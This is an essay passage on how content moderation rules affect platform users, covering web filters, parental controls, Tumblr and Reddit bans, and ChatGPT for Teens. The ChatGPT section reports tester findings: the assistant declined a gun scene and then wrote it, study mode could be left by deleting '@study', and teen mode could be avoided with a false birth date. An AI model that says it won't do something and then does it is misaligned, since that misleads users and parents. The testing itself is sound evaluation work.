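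It is much harder to show that the private rooms made AOL win. That would require knowing how many members used them and how many would have left if AOL had closed them, and no such figures seem to exist. The estimate that chat took up a quarter of members' hours includes public rooms, which guides patrolled and where some of the sexual conversation also took place. There was also no version of AOL with the same disks and prices but no private rooms to use as a comparison.

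AOL's success also doesn't show that its arrangement was good. Members used the private rooms for lawful conversations that Prodigy would have rejected, but also to trade images of child abuse. AOL couldn't reliably stop the trade and still allow the conversations unless someone looked inside the rooms, which its executives had decided not to do.

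## Do people choose filtering when it is offered?

When a company offers a free filter, few people turn it on, but many more keep one that is already on. Optional filters test the moderation claim better than the competition between Prodigy and AOL does. Prodigy and AOL differed in price, marketing and features as well as rules, whereas a household can have the same internet connection at the same price with or without a filter.

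### How a filter decides what to block

The simplest web filter works from a list. Its maker sorts websites into categories such as pornography, gambling and drugs, and the software blocks any address in a category the customer has chosen. It can't stop a site that nobody has listed yet, and it may block a whole site because of a few pages. A keyword filter can check a new page for forbidden words, but it makes the kind of mistake that annoyed Prodigy's dog owners. A classifier scores each page using many clues at once, such as its words and the sites it links to, and the filter blocks every page that scores above a cutoff.

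Pornographic pages mostly get high scores and medical pages low ones, but the scores overlap because a page about breast cancer or contraception shares some vocabulary with pornography. A better classifier reduces the overlap, but with any given classifier, a customer who lowers the cutoff to block more pornography has to accept more blocked medical pages. People who compile lists face the same choice with borderline sites.

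*See No Evil*, a 2002 study by Richardson and Resnick, tested six filters used in schools and libraries. The Kaiser Family Foundation, an American health research charity, funded it. The least strict setting blocked only pornography. The intermediate setting, based on a state's school network, also blocked subjects such as nudity, drugs and hate, and the strictest blocked more. The researchers searched for 24 health topics as well as pornography, according to California Healthline's *Internet Filters Often Block Sexual Health Information, Study Finds*. NDTV reports the average results.

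| Setting | Pornographic sites blocked | Health sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least strict | 87% | 1.4% |
| Intermediate | 90% | 5% |
| Strictest | 91% | 24% |

Moving from the least strict setting to the strictest would block 40 more of every 1,000 pornographic sites and 226 more of every 1,000 health sites. Sexual health sites were affected most, with the filters blocking nearly 9% of them at the least strict setting and about half at the strictest, according to The Advocate's *Study* (2002).

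Some of this extra blocking was deliberate. A school that blocks everything about drugs will probably block pages about addiction too, even if its software works perfectly. PBS NewsHour's *Internet Filters Can Block Health Information, Study Says* (2002) reported that the setting made more difference than the brand of filter. The administrators who chose the settings were therefore responsible for much of the overblocking. They tended to be cautious. InternetNews' *Study* describes a survey of 20 school and library systems in which only one used the least strict setting.

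Even a low error rate produces many mistakes when most pages are harmless. Suppose a student opens 1,000 pages, of which 10 are pornographic, and the intermediate setting blocks harmless pages as often as it blocked health sites. It would block nine pornographic pages and about 50 harmless ones, so roughly five out of six blocked pages would be harmless. The real proportion is probably lower, because a page about football is easier to classify than one about contraception. But a family that mostly notices the mistakes has a reason to turn the filter off, even if it approves of filtering.

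### Why American courts preferred filters to bans

In 1996 Congress tried to keep indecent material away from children with the Communications Decency Act, part of the same legislation as Section 230. The act made it a crime to display such material where a person under 18 could see it, with penalties of up to two years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

AOL opposed the law and pointed to the parental controls it had offered for more than two years. Swisher's chapter *truth, justice, and a little bit of sex chat* describes AOL's lawyer, Bill Burrington, making this argument outside the Supreme Court in March 1997. A campaigner named Jodi Hoffman interrupted him, shouting that she had used the controls and they didn't work. AOL also had a commercial reason to prefer filters to a ban, because it was privately exploring a paid channel for adult content during the debate over the law.

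The Supreme Court struck down the ban on online indecency in June 1997, in *Reno v. ACLU*. Most websites could not practically tell children from adults, so the safest way to obey the law was to remove lawful material for everyone, whereas a filter affects only the home where a parent installs it.

Congress tried again in 1998 with the Child Online Protection Act, which covered only commercial websites and material "harmful to minors". A site could protect itself by checking for a credit card or other proof of age. The law never took effect. In 2004 the Supreme Court voted five to four to keep it on hold. The Court reasoned that filters restricted adults less and might also work better, because they could block foreign sites that an American law could hardly reach. A federal judge permanently blocked the law in 2007 after a trial, and the Supreme Court declined to revive it in 2009.

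Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting in 2004, objected that parents already had filters and many children were still seeing pornography. A filter protects a child only if a parent installs it and keeps it on, so the strength of the courts' argument depends partly on how many parents do. The Supreme Court has since become more willing to accept age checks, and in 2025 it upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornography sites.

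A law passed in 2000 made filters compulsory in schools and libraries that took certain federal funds. According to Government Technology, judges in Philadelphia ruled against part of the law because filters also block sites on politics, health and science. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2003, partly because an adult could ask a librarian to turn the filter off. Asking is easy enough for someone researching breast cancer, but someone worried about a sexually transmitted disease may prefer to go without the information.

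In 2002 Congress also tried to give children a separate part of the web by creating .kids.us, a set of addresses for sites suitable for children under 13. Sites there couldn't link to pages elsewhere, and could offer chat only if they showed that it was safe. Few organizations used .kids.us, and it was suspended in 2012. Its failure is weak evidence of whether parents wanted safe websites, because they had almost nothing to visit there. A children's museum could reach the same families from its ordinary address, without a second site or the restrictions on links, much as Playbill could reach its readers without AOL.

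### What British broadband customers chose

Britain has better evidence of what households do when asked directly. Under an agreement with the government, the country's four largest broadband providers had to ask new customers whether they wanted a filter. The filter was free and ran on the provider's network, so it covered every device using the home connection. Ofcom, the communications regulator, published figures in July 2014 and December 2015.

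| Provider | New customers with the filter, 2014 | Customers with the filter, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Sky | 8% | 30–40% |
| TalkTalk | 36% | 14% |
| BT | 5% | 6% |
| Virgin Media | 4% | 12% |

The earlier figures are in Open Rights Group's *Ofcom report shows consumers don’t want filters*, and the later ones in News Sniffer's *Porn filters not widely used in UK says Ofcom*. The later figures seem to cover all customers, including those who joined before the filters existed, which probably explains why TalkTalk's share appears to have fallen so sharply.

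Virgin Media's 4% warrants particular caution. According to ITPro's *Just one in seven households use porn filters*, the company asked only 35% of its new customers whether they wanted filtering, because the engineers who installed the connection often skipped the question.

News Sniffer reports that TalkTalk attributed its high share of customers using the filter in 2014 to a pre-ticked box. Only 20% of its customers had turned the filter on when it was first introduced without the pre-ticked box. Open Rights Group, which campaigns against this kind of filtering, notes that 64% still turned it down after the change. But the box may not explain the whole difference between TalkTalk and its rivals, because the government had announced that all the providers would preselect the filter. TalkTalk had also offered its filter since May 2011, more than two years before BT and Sky, and may have attracted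 families who wanted one.

Sky provides stronger evidence of a default effect. By 2015 it was turning the filter on for customers who ignored its request to choose, and the share of its customers with a filter rose from 8% to at least 30%. BT's share hardly moved. Including existing customers in the count doesn't easily explain Sky's rise, because Ofcom found that new customers were more likely than existing ones to use filters. Demand for filtering among Sky's customers probably didn't quadruple in 17 months, so many of them must have done nothing. Some may not have known that they had a filter.

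If most people switched off a free filter, that would count against the moderation claim. At all four companies, most customers went without one, including at least 60% of Sky's. This is less clear evidence against the claim than it first appears, because many of those customers had no children at home and little reason to want a filter designed to protect children.

Surveys of parents give a higher figure. ISPreview's *Ofcom Reveals UK Attitudes Toward Network Level Filtering by ISPs* (2017) reports that 37% of parents with children aged 5 to 15 used these filters, and that the vast majority of those who did found them useful. This is compatible with the low shares among all customers. If we assume that three in ten homes had a child of that age and that 37% of those homes used the filters, then 11% of all homes would have been using them for a child that age, close to the shares at TalkTalk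 and Virgin Media in 2015.

Many of the other parents had never decided whether to use a filter. In 2015, only 57% of parents of children aged 5 to 15 knew that these filters existed, and 78% said they trusted their children to use the internet safely. So although most British parents did not use a filter, the figures don't show that most of them had considered one and rejected it.

### Parental controls on social apps

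Far fewer families use the optional controls on social apps. These usually require a parent to open an account and link it to the child's, with the child's agreement. Snapchat's Family Center lets parents see whom their teenagers are talking to. In *Questions for the Record for Mr. Evan Spiegel* (2024), the company's chief executive told senators that about 200,000 parents used it and about 400,000 teenagers had linked their accounts. Snapchat had about 60 million daily users aged 13 to 17 worldwide, so about one in 150 was linked. *Testimony of Evan Spiegel* (2024) reports more than 20 million teenage Snapchat users in the United States, so even if every linked teenager lived there, the share would be at most 2%.

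Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, had a similar rate. The Hill reports that 15,500 children's accounts were linked to a parent, while about 2.7 million Americans under 18 used the service each month.

When senators asked Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, how many accounts parents supervised, it didn't give a number. It said instead that over 90% of the parents and teenagers who started using its supervision tools still had them after 30 days (Meta, 2024). That figure helps in judging whether people who try supervision dislike it, but it leaves out everyone who never tried it.

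The same omission came up in court in August 2026, when 29 states accused Meta of deliberately hooking children on its apps. In 2021 the company had announced that more than 90% of teenagers who turned on Take a Break, a reminder to stop scrolling, kept it on. Internal documents described in SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool* showed that only 1.8% had adopted it. If 90% of them kept it on, about 1.6% of accounts were still using it. Adoption of Quiet Mode, which silences notifications at night, was 8.7%. Instagram head Adam Mosseri testified that use of one of the features had since risen considerably, and that Meta later turned the tools on by default for teenagers.

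Defaults had a very different result at the same company. Instagram put teenagers on the strictest setting of a control that makes sensitive posts harder to come across, and Meta told the Senate that 99% of them were still on it a year later. They didn't necessarily stay because they liked it. Some may never have noticed the setting, and those under 16 with supervised accounts needed a parent's approval to loosen it. The figure also comes from Meta, which had an interest in showing that its protections lasted.

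Companies also had reasons not to promote these controls. George Volichenko, a former Instagram data scientist, testified that Meta's leadership refused to turn on Quiet Mode by default for younger teenagers, and that the setting was hard to find. He said turning safety features on by default would have noticeably reduced use of the app. Norring (2026), a campaigner whose son died after buying a counterfeit pill from a dealer on Snapchat, gave senators unsealed company documents. In one, Snap said the main purpose of Family Center was to have something to show regulators, interested parents and the press, rather than to urge everyone to adopt it. Norring chose the documents to make a case against the companies, but they are a good reason not to treat 1% uptake as a measure of what parents want.

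It is also unclear how much these tools would help the families who don't use them. According to testimony reported by The American Bazaar, Project MYST, a study by Meta and the University of Chicago, found that parental supervision and limits had little effect on how teenagers used social media. That finding is about habits such as spending too long online, so a filter could still keep a child from seeing a particular video.

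### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI relied mostly on defaults when it launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026. Users it identifies as under 18, by stated age or by estimate, get the stricter rules automatically. A setting called "Reduce sensitive content" is on by default, and teenagers can't turn it off. Because nearly every teenager OpenAI identifies will have the filter, the number who use it won't show how many wanted it.

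Parents can choose to link their account to their teenager's, which lets them block use at certain hours, change some settings and receive alerts about conversations that suggest a serious risk. Teenagers can end the link at any time. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, asked at the launch how many families had linked accounts, but OpenAI hasn't published a figure. Other assistants are adopting similar tools. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, describes an optional control that shows parents the topics their children ask about but not the conversations.

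Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews technology for families, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. The group reported in *ChatGPT for Teens* that the assistant refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay, just as it had before the launch. It missed less obvious cases. It turned down "I want to kiss you", but when a tester asked, "Are you cheating on me?", it answered as a partner. In another test it said it wouldn't act out a scene with a gun, then wrote the scene.

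The homework features were easier to avoid. A parent can set hours in which new chats open in a tutoring mode, but a teenager can leave it by deleting the word "@study" from a message. Outside that mode, ChatGPT suggested tutoring in 91% of tests but still completed the homework in all 80 tests. Before the launch, it completed the homework in about 80% of tests. The model may have changed between the two rounds of testing, so the new features may not have caused the increase.

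The parental alerts attracted the most attention. Testers linked more than a dozen new accounts to parents and used them to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders explicitly for up to an hour, without triggering an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Some test accounts had been linked for less than three hours, but others for longer. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings.

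The number in that headline comes from a separate test on an older account, and makes the alerts look worse than they were. One alert covered suicide or self-harm and the other covered eating disorders, and each arrived within an hour of the testers raising the subject. A parent who has had one warning about suicide doesn't need another for every later message. The lack of alerts on the new accounts is more worrying, because a parent who links an account may assume that an alert will come the first time a child mentions suicide.

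An alert system has a cutoff too. If it warns parents about every sad remark, parents may start to ignore the alerts, and teenagers may stop confiding in the assistant or unlink their accounts. ChatGPT already had a similar problem with its advice to get help. It referred users to a crisis or medical service in response to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, although experts had judged that none of the 30 needed such a referral.

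Teenagers can avoid the teenage version of ChatGPT by entering an earlier birth date at sign-up. Testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days about puberty, middle school and similar subjects. Some of ChatGPT's replies referred to the user as a 13-year-old, but none of the accounts moved to the teenage version. A longer trial might have triggered the switch. Still, an age-based default works only if the company knows the user's age.

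### Filters for children and filters for oneself

A parent can want a filter for a ten-year-old without wanting one personally. The British network filters covered the whole home, so a couple who wanted to block pornography for their son usually had to block it for themselves too. Some parents who approved of filtering may have declined it for that reason. OpenAI's version for teenagers avoids this problem because parents keep their own accounts.

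There is much less evidence about filters that people choose for themselves. The closest examples are Take a Break and Quiet Mode, which teenagers could turn on without a parent, though few did. But those tools limit when people use an app, not what they see. Google's SafeSearch, which is closer to a content filter, has blurred explicit images in search results by default since 2023, including for adults, most of whom can turn the blurring off. Without figures for how many do, we can't tell from its wide use whether they like it.

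The British filters also dealt mainly with websites that people have to look for. Adults who don't want pornography can mostly avoid it by not visiting pornographic sites, so a filter does little for them. Insults in a forum are harder to avoid because they appear among the posts people came to read, so somebody could reasonably turn down a broadband filter and still prefer a moderated forum. The low uptake is therefore stronger evidence about erotica on an assistant, which people mostly get by asking for it, than about abuse on a social network.

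If OpenAI launches its planned mode for adult content, it can see how many adults choose looser rules for themselves. But if only 10% turn it on, the other 90% won't necessarily prefer the restrictions, because many will never open the settings and others won't want to send a selfie or an identity document to prove their age. A better test would be to ask adults who have already proved their age to pick either version, with neither preselected, and to check a few months later how many had switched.

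## What happens when a service changes its rules?

A rule change makes it easier to see how much the rules matter to users, because the same people are using the same software before and after. In the cases with good figures, most users stayed, whether the rules became stricter or looser. People were more likely to leave when the change took away what they had come for. The communities that left lasted longer when their members ran the new site themselves.

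### Tumblr's ban on adult images

In November 2018 Apple removed Tumblr, a blogging site popular with artists and fans, from its App Store because some users had posted images of child sexual abuse. On December 3 Tumblr announced that it would ban most sexual images starting December 17. The new rules still allowed written erotica and nudity in art, according to Stampler's *Tumblr to Ban ‘Adult Content.’ Some Users Aren’t Happy* (2018).

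SimilarWeb, a firm that estimates website traffic, put visits to Tumblr at 521 million in December, 437 million in January and 370 million in February. The Star's *Over 150 million users have ditched no-porn Tumblr so far* (2019) mistook lost visits for lost users. Someone who opens a site once a day makes about 30 visits a month, so five million such people leaving would explain the whole drop, as would a much larger number staying but visiting less often.

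February is also a short month, so the table below gives daily averages. It also includes an earlier figure from Techweez's *Tumblr loses traffic over porn ban* (2019).

| Month | Visits | Visits per day |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | 642 million | 22.9 million |
| December 2018 | 521 million | 16.8 million |
| January 2019 | 437 million | 14.1 million |
| February 2019 | 370 million | 13.2 million |

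Monthly visits fell 29% from December to February, but visits per day fell 21%. Most of the daily decline came in January, so the loss was already slowing.

Tumblr was also shrinking before the ban, with daily visits falling by about 3% a month between February and December 2018. If that had continued, Tumblr would have had about 15.8 million visits a day in February 2019. It actually had about a sixth fewer. The share of revenue that a ban costs a service, *s*, may therefore be closer to a sixth than to 29% for Tumblr.

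Even that estimate is rough, because December was an unusual month. The ban covered its last two weeks, and the announcement probably brought in people who wanted to protest or save their blogs. The app was also missing from Apple's store until December 13. SimilarWeb's figures cover only the website, so anyone who used a browser until the app came back would appear to have left Tumblr in January. But few people seem to have switched to the app this way. Business Insider's *A year after Tumblr's porn ban, some users are still struggling* (2019) reports that first-time downloads fell by 32% in the year after the ban.

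The drop in downloads is a problem for the moderation claim. Tumblr defended the ban as a way to achieve "long-term growth among more types of users", according to Statista's *Porn Ban Hits Tumblr Where It Hurts*. There was some reason to expect such growth, since research from 2016 had found that 28% of Tumblr's users came across pornography there without meaning to, while 22% viewed it. If pornography had been keeping many people away, removing it should have brought some of them in, but there is no sign that it did, at least in the first year.

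But Tumblr's ban was clumsy, and a better one might have done it less harm. Its software flagged pictures of breakfast, and it flagged an artist's photograph of a spool of thread four times. Artists and fans who never posted pornography lost readers or friends when others left. According to The Mary Sue's *Tumblr’s Traffic Continues to Fall After Misguided NSFW Content Ban*, some fans moved to Twitter and Reddit, which allowed adult material, and others to older sites such as Dreamwidth and DeviantArt.

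In August 2019 Tumblr's owner, Verizon, sold it, reportedly for under $3 million. Yahoo had paid $1.1 billion for it in 2013, when its user base was already starting to shrink, so the ban can't explain all of the drop in price. The new owner kept the ban, citing potential trouble with app stores and payment companies.

### Who left Reddit and who stayed

Reddit's bans are more informative than Tumblr's because researchers could follow individual accounts. In June 2015 Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate, a forum with over 150,000 subscribers who mocked overweight people, and later that summer a smaller racist forum. It didn't ban the members of either forum, so they could keep posting elsewhere on the site.

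*You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) matched each of 22,211 people who had posted in r/fatpeoplehate with someone who had not. The matched users had accounts of about the same age, had posted about as much, and used forums popular with r/fatpeoplehate's members. After the ban, 21% of r/fatpeoplehate's posters stopped using Reddit, compared with 10% of the matched users, so the ban seems to have driven away about 11% of the posters. For the racist forum, the difference was only about 4 percentage points.

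Studies disagree about whether banning a community made the people who stayed less active. *The Aftermath of Disbanding an Online Hateful Community* (2018) found that r/fatpeoplehate's active members commented much less after the ban. Chandrasekharan and colleagues also found a decline, but the matched users' posting fell in much the same way, so the ban probably didn't cause it.

The best-known result is that users who stayed used at least 80% less hate speech. To measure this, the researchers collected words distinctive of the two banned forums and kept those that people mostly used hatefully. But the figures from before the ban included posts in the banned forums, so someone who had used these words only in r/fatpeoplehate would show a fall of 100% without having changed how they wrote anywhere else.

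*Can hate speech be banned online?* (Di Lizia and Shevchenko, 2026) avoids this problem by leaving out the banned forums. It compares users of the roughly 2,000 forums that Reddit closed at once in June 2020 with people on the rest of the site. After the ban, the affected users' comments elsewhere contained about 20% fewer slurs. The reduction also appeared in a comparison with other people in the same discussions, so it wasn't just a result of moving to politer forums. The 20% fall is a better estimate of how much a ban changes the way people write than the other study's 80%, although the two studies covered different groups.

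Di Lizia and Shevchenko also found that the banned forums' most active users wrote 10% more comments on the rest of Reddit. They conclude that a ban needn't reduce activity, but their figures leave out the comments Reddit lost when it closed the forums. If someone wrote 100 comments a week, 30 of them in a banned forum, and the other 70 rose by 10%, that person would now write 77, almost a quarter fewer than before.

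Chandrasekharan and colleagues found no significant rise in hate speech in the 1,201 forums where former members of r/fatpeoplehate had at least doubled their posting after Reddit closed it. This is evidence against the common worry that members of a closed hateful forum will spoil other forums. Members also opened replacements such as r/fatpeoplehate2, but Reddit closed these or they died out within weeks.

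### Two communities that built their own sites

A ban that works for Reddit may still cause *displacement*, the continuation of a banned activity on another service. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) examines two communities that moved to their own websites. One was r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, where Reddit stopped most members from posting in February 2020. The other was r/Incels, a forum for men who blamed their looks for not having a partner, which Reddit banned in November 2017.

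r/The_Donald and r/Incels both lost most of their active members. In the 120 days before Reddit acted, 80,002 people posted in r/The_Donald, and 38,510 posted on its new site in the 120 days afterwards. For r/Incels, the number fell from 18,088 to 2,270.

The amount they wrote is harder to interpret. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues estimate that daily posts suddenly dropped by 55% at the Trump community and 73% at the other, compared with the trend before the move and leaving out 15 days on either side of it. The totals for the full 120 days changed less. The Trump community wrote 2.67 million posts and comments after the move, down from 2.95 million, and the other community wrote about 15% more than before. Posting on the Trump site recovered over the period, possibly because of the protests after the killing of George Floyd in May 2020.

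The people who moved had already been heavy posters. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues looked for identical usernames on Reddit and the new sites and found 8,651 for the Trump community. These users had averaged 127 posts on Reddit, compared with 37 for the whole forum. Most posted less after the move, so the ban doesn't seem to have made them more active. The busiest quarter of these users had the largest drop, though some of that would have happened anyway, because people selected for being unusually busy in one period tend to be less busy in the next.

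The Trump community also became more hostile. Among posts that mentioned its favourite targets, such as Democrats and leftists, the share that software rated as toxic rose by about two-fifths. The other community showed no clear change. A ban can therefore shrink a group but make its remaining members more hostile, at least for a few months.

### How Voat changed

Many of the people Reddit displaced went to Voat, a copy of Reddit that opened in 2014 and moderated very little. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (Monti, Cinelli and colleagues, 2023) estimates how many members of two banned forums, r/fatpeoplehate and r/GreatAwakening, moved there. r/GreatAwakening, which Reddit closed in September 2018, was for followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory.

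| After the ban | r/fatpeoplehate | r/GreatAwakening |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on Reddit only | 65% | 30% |
| Stayed on Reddit and joined Voat | about 15% | about 30% |
| Left Reddit for Voat | 4% | 20% |
| Left Reddit without joining Voat | about 16% | about 20% |

Monti and colleagues think that mocking overweight people was a casual pastime for many members, whereas QAnon was part of its followers' identity. But Voat had also changed by the time the second group needed somewhere to go. It was tiny in June 2015, and the rush of new visitors crashed its servers. By 2018 it was larger and already had several QAnon forums.

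The estimates also depend on some guesswork. Monti and colleagues assumed that an unusual rise in new accounts was due to people arriving from Reddit, and that matching usernames belonged to the same person. Ahmed (2026), in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, warns against treating every burst of activity as migration. Posts and comments in Voat's version of r/fatpeoplehate rose from 180 in the 90 days before the ban to 46,750 in the 90 days after. Most of the people posting probably came from Reddit, but a count of posts and comments can't show how many people there were or whether they had left Reddit.

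The newcomers changed Voat for people who had nothing to do with the banned forums. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues, 2025) examines six Voat forums on ordinary subjects such as games, technology and funny pictures. Their average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from about 0.12 in late 2015 to more than 0.24 in mid-2018. Voat's forum for funny posts became more than twice as toxic over those years, while Reddit's stayed about the same. Voat's technology forum was no worse than Reddit's overall, perhaps because arguments about software involve fewer insults.

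The newcomers changed Voat through their numbers. Very few became central members of these forums, and for the first few years they mostly talked to one another. Meanwhile, the number of active older members fell from about 800 to 200. This resembles the way a forum loses its least tolerant members first. But the Reddit bans may not be the whole explanation, because some older members would have left anyway and some newcomers had probably never belonged to a banned forum.

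Voat closed in December 2020. Its chief executive said that an investor had stopped paying in March and that there was no money left to run the site. Some of its forums still had stable groups of users. Voat's loose rules had attracted users, but a site known for taking in people Reddit had banned was always going to have trouble attracting advertisers and investors.

### What fans built after LiveJournal

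Fans who write stories about existing characters have also moved many times, with better results. In 2007, during a crackdown on sexual content, the blogging site LiveJournal suspended hundreds of journals, including some that discussed or published fan fiction. Fans called the episode Strikethrough because the site crossed out the names of suspended journals.

In *Moving Across Lands*, Fiesler and Dym (2020) traced three decades of moves like this one, drawing on 28 interviews and 1,886 survey responses from fans. The fans had used sites ranging from Usenet to Tumblr to fan-built sites. In a thread that the blogger goth_is_not_emo reposted, Fiesler wrote that LiveJournal's bans on adult content had essentially killed it as a home for fans.

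Fans were slow to leave LiveJournal after Strikethrough in 2007. Fansplaining's *Episode 91* describes a graph of fans' site use in which LiveJournal peaked around 2011, four years later. Many fans may have been unhappy in 2007 but had nowhere better to go until other sites were ready. The graph's data come from a survey that asked people to remember what they had used years earlier, so the exact date of the peak is uncertain.

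Fans had begun planning their own archive shortly before Strikethrough, partly because they distrusted companies that wanted to profit from their stories. In a 2018 talk, Fiesler and Dym quoted a fan who noted that the community already had project managers, coders and designers, and asked, "can’t we do this?" Fans built Archive of Our Own, which opened to the public in 2009 and was still growing in 2018. A nonprofit runs it, mostly with volunteers and donations. Because LiveJournal had published its code, former employees could also use it to start Dreamwidth in 2009, which helped people escape the change in content rules.

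Both Voat and Archive of Our Own accepted material that larger sites had rejected, but the archive's users helped build and fund it. It was also a good place to find stories, so they had a reason to use it regardless of bans elsewhere. Writers label their work with ratings and warnings, so readers can avoid explicit stories without anyone deleting them. Many newcomers joined Voat mainly because Reddit had thrown them out, and that gave other people little reason to join.

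A site doesn't need to be popular with the wider public to survive. The sites that replaced r/The_Donald and r/Incels also outlasted Voat, though at new addresses. Like the fan archive, they had organizers who cared about one community. r/The_Donald's moderators set up their site months before Reddit stopped most members from posting, advertised it at the top of the forum and let people reserve their old usernames.

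### Looser rules at Twitter and Meta

If the moderation claim is right, a service that loosens its rules should lose ordinary users. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, cut its staff and restored many banned accounts. Many users said they were moving to Mastodon, a network of independently run servers.

*Reddit Rehab* (Waltenberger, Voggenreiter and colleagues, 2025) reviews the early research on the move from Twitter to Mastodon. One study found that only 2.26% of a sample of Twitter users who had joined Mastodon, the group most likely to leave, had deleted their Twitter accounts. Another found that people often used both services for a while and then went back to Twitter. A third attributed academics' return to the lack of a suitable alternative.

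Advertisers left Twitter more readily than users did. In July 2023 Musk said that its advertising revenue had fallen by about half. The influence of gatekeepers explains this more easily than users' tastes do, although some advertisers were probably reacting to Musk's own posts.

Better alternatives to Twitter arrived later. Meta opened Threads in July 2023 and let people sign up with their Instagram accounts, which brought in 100 million people within five days. By August 2025 it had more than 400 million monthly users. Bluesky, a smaller rival, grew from about 10 million accounts in September 2024 to more than 25 million by the end of the year. Much of that growth came just after the US presidential election. Bluesky had about 40 million accounts by late 2025, but many were inactive. Twitter, now called X, still had hundreds of millions of users by its own count.

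Musk also changed how accounts were verified, charged for some features and campaigned for Donald Trump, so it is hard to say how much of this movement was a response to moderation.

Meta's own rule change makes moderation an even less likely explanation for the growth of Threads. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech, including on Threads. Threads still gained about 80 million monthly users between January and August. The number of people who used at least one of Meta's apps each day rose from 3.35 billion in December 2024 to 3.48 billion in June 2025. There was no mass departure, although the daily totals include WhatsApp, where the changes had little effect, and could hide losses among particular groups.

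A tighter rule can take away something a person uses every day, while a looser one usually adds unpleasant posts gradually. Many people may never notice the change, especially if they mainly read posts from friends. Others may spend less time on the site without closing their accounts. The number of users is therefore a weak measure of how people feel about looser rules, and six months may be too short for a forum to lose its less tolerant members.

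### When Reddit shut out other companies' apps

In 2023 Reddit lost users because it began charging developers for access to its data, a change that had little to do with content rules. The charges made popular independent apps such as Apollo too expensive to run. Thousands of forums closed temporarily in protest, but Reddit still cut off the apps on July 1. The apps' users could still read the same forums through Reddit's own app or website.

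Waltenberger and colleagues followed 9,125 people who had posted in forums about six of these apps. The average number active each day fell by 22% after the shutdown, and their comments fell by 16%. On June 30 alone, 331 of them posted their last comment, compared with about six on a normal day. About 45% of the people who had publicly threatened to leave did so.

The 22% figure is about the same as the share of r/fatpeoplehate's posters who stopped using Reddit, which suggests that losing a favourite app can matter as much to some people as losing a favourite forum. But Reddit's decision doesn't explain all of either figure. In the study of r/fatpeoplehate, 10% of the matched users also stopped posting, and the study of the apps had no matched group. People who post in a forum about an app are also probably more attached to it than most of its users.

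The departures made no visible difference to Reddit as a whole. Apollo had about 900,000 daily users and Reddit about 73 million. If 22% of Apollo's users had left, Reddit would have lost about 200,000 daily users, or 0.3%. The protesters drew a lot of attention because many were moderators, who could close whole forums, but most readers had never used the apps.

### The difficulty of leaving together

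Someone who dislikes a new rule may still stay because their friends do. Suppose 50 friends would each switch to another site, but only if most of the others did too. If each waits for the rest, nobody moves. A shared deadline and an agreed destination make it easier to leave together, and r/The_Donald's moderators provided the destination.

People who bring their friends along also have more reason to stay at the new site. Monti and colleagues compared who talked to whom before and after the move to Voat. Members of r/GreatAwakening re-established about 17% of their old connections there, compared with less than 10% for members of r/fatpeoplehate. Users of companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI mostly talk to a program, so they have fewer friends to bring.

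Pornography sites are a clearer case, because most visitors have no friends there. Since 2023, many American states have required these sites to check visitors' ages. Pornhub began checking ages in Louisiana, and its owner later said that traffic there had fallen by about 80%. Pornhub blocked all visitors in most of the other states with these laws.

Pornhub's owner argued that people had gone to sites that ignored the law. It had a commercial interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible, since people could switch within seconds to a site that didn't ask for an identity document. Some of the missing visitors may have used a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a person in Louisiana appear to be somewhere else. Others may have stopped watching pornography, as the legislators hoped, but Pornhub's traffic figures can't show how many did.

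## How far the comparison reaches: what refusals cost an assistant

Forums and social networks connect people with one another, while an assistant mostly talks to one person at a time. This changes whom its rules protect and how hard it is for users to leave. An assistant's maker also produces the answers. Answering some of the requests that an assistant refuses could help somebody carry out a cyberattack, a problem the makers of web filters never had. Some of these differences favour permissive assistants and others restricted ones.

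### A conversation with no bystanders

The main argument for moderating a forum is that a few abusive members drive away the people who tolerate abuse least. A private chat with an assistant has no other members to drive away. If one customer asks for a gory story, the others never see it, much as most AOL families never saw what went on in its private rooms. This favours permissive assistants, because a company can loosen its rules to please the customers who want such stories without offending the rest.

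An assistant can still offend its own user. A parent who asks for a bedtime story and gets one about a murder has a good reason to try another assistant. But the company can prevent that by making gentle stories the default, without refusing people who ask for a murder story. A forum usually has to hide or remove somebody's post to keep unpleasant material away from people who don't want it, while an assistant can keep such material from its users with far fewer refusals.

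A chat's privacy also doesn't protect outsiders. If someone uses an assistant to make a fake nude picture of a classmate, the classmate may never have used it. Restrictions on such requests protect people who aren't customers, so customers' preferences are a poor guide to whether a company will keep those restrictions.

### Taking one request elsewhere

Someone whose assistant refuses a request can paste it into a rival's website a minute later, and doesn't need to persuade friends to move too. Saved conversations, a yearly subscription or an employer's choice of software may keep some people from switching, but users should still leave an assistant over its refusals more easily than they leave a forum over its rules. This again favours permissive assistants.

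But because switching is easy, a person can also take one request to a permissive assistant and return to their usual one for the next. The restricted assistant then loses that conversation but may keep the customer, so a permissive rival could handle many requests without becoming many people's main assistant.

### The company as author

Refusing a request does an assistant more harm than removing a post does a platform. Reddit annoys one writer when it removes an insult, but it may please thousands of readers. An assistant's refusal is read only by the person it annoys.

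On the other hand, the company may be legally responsible for its assistant's answers, and any embarrassing answers appear under the company's name. These risks push companies to restrict their assistants even if their users would prefer fewer refusals, as the gatekeeper explanation predicts.

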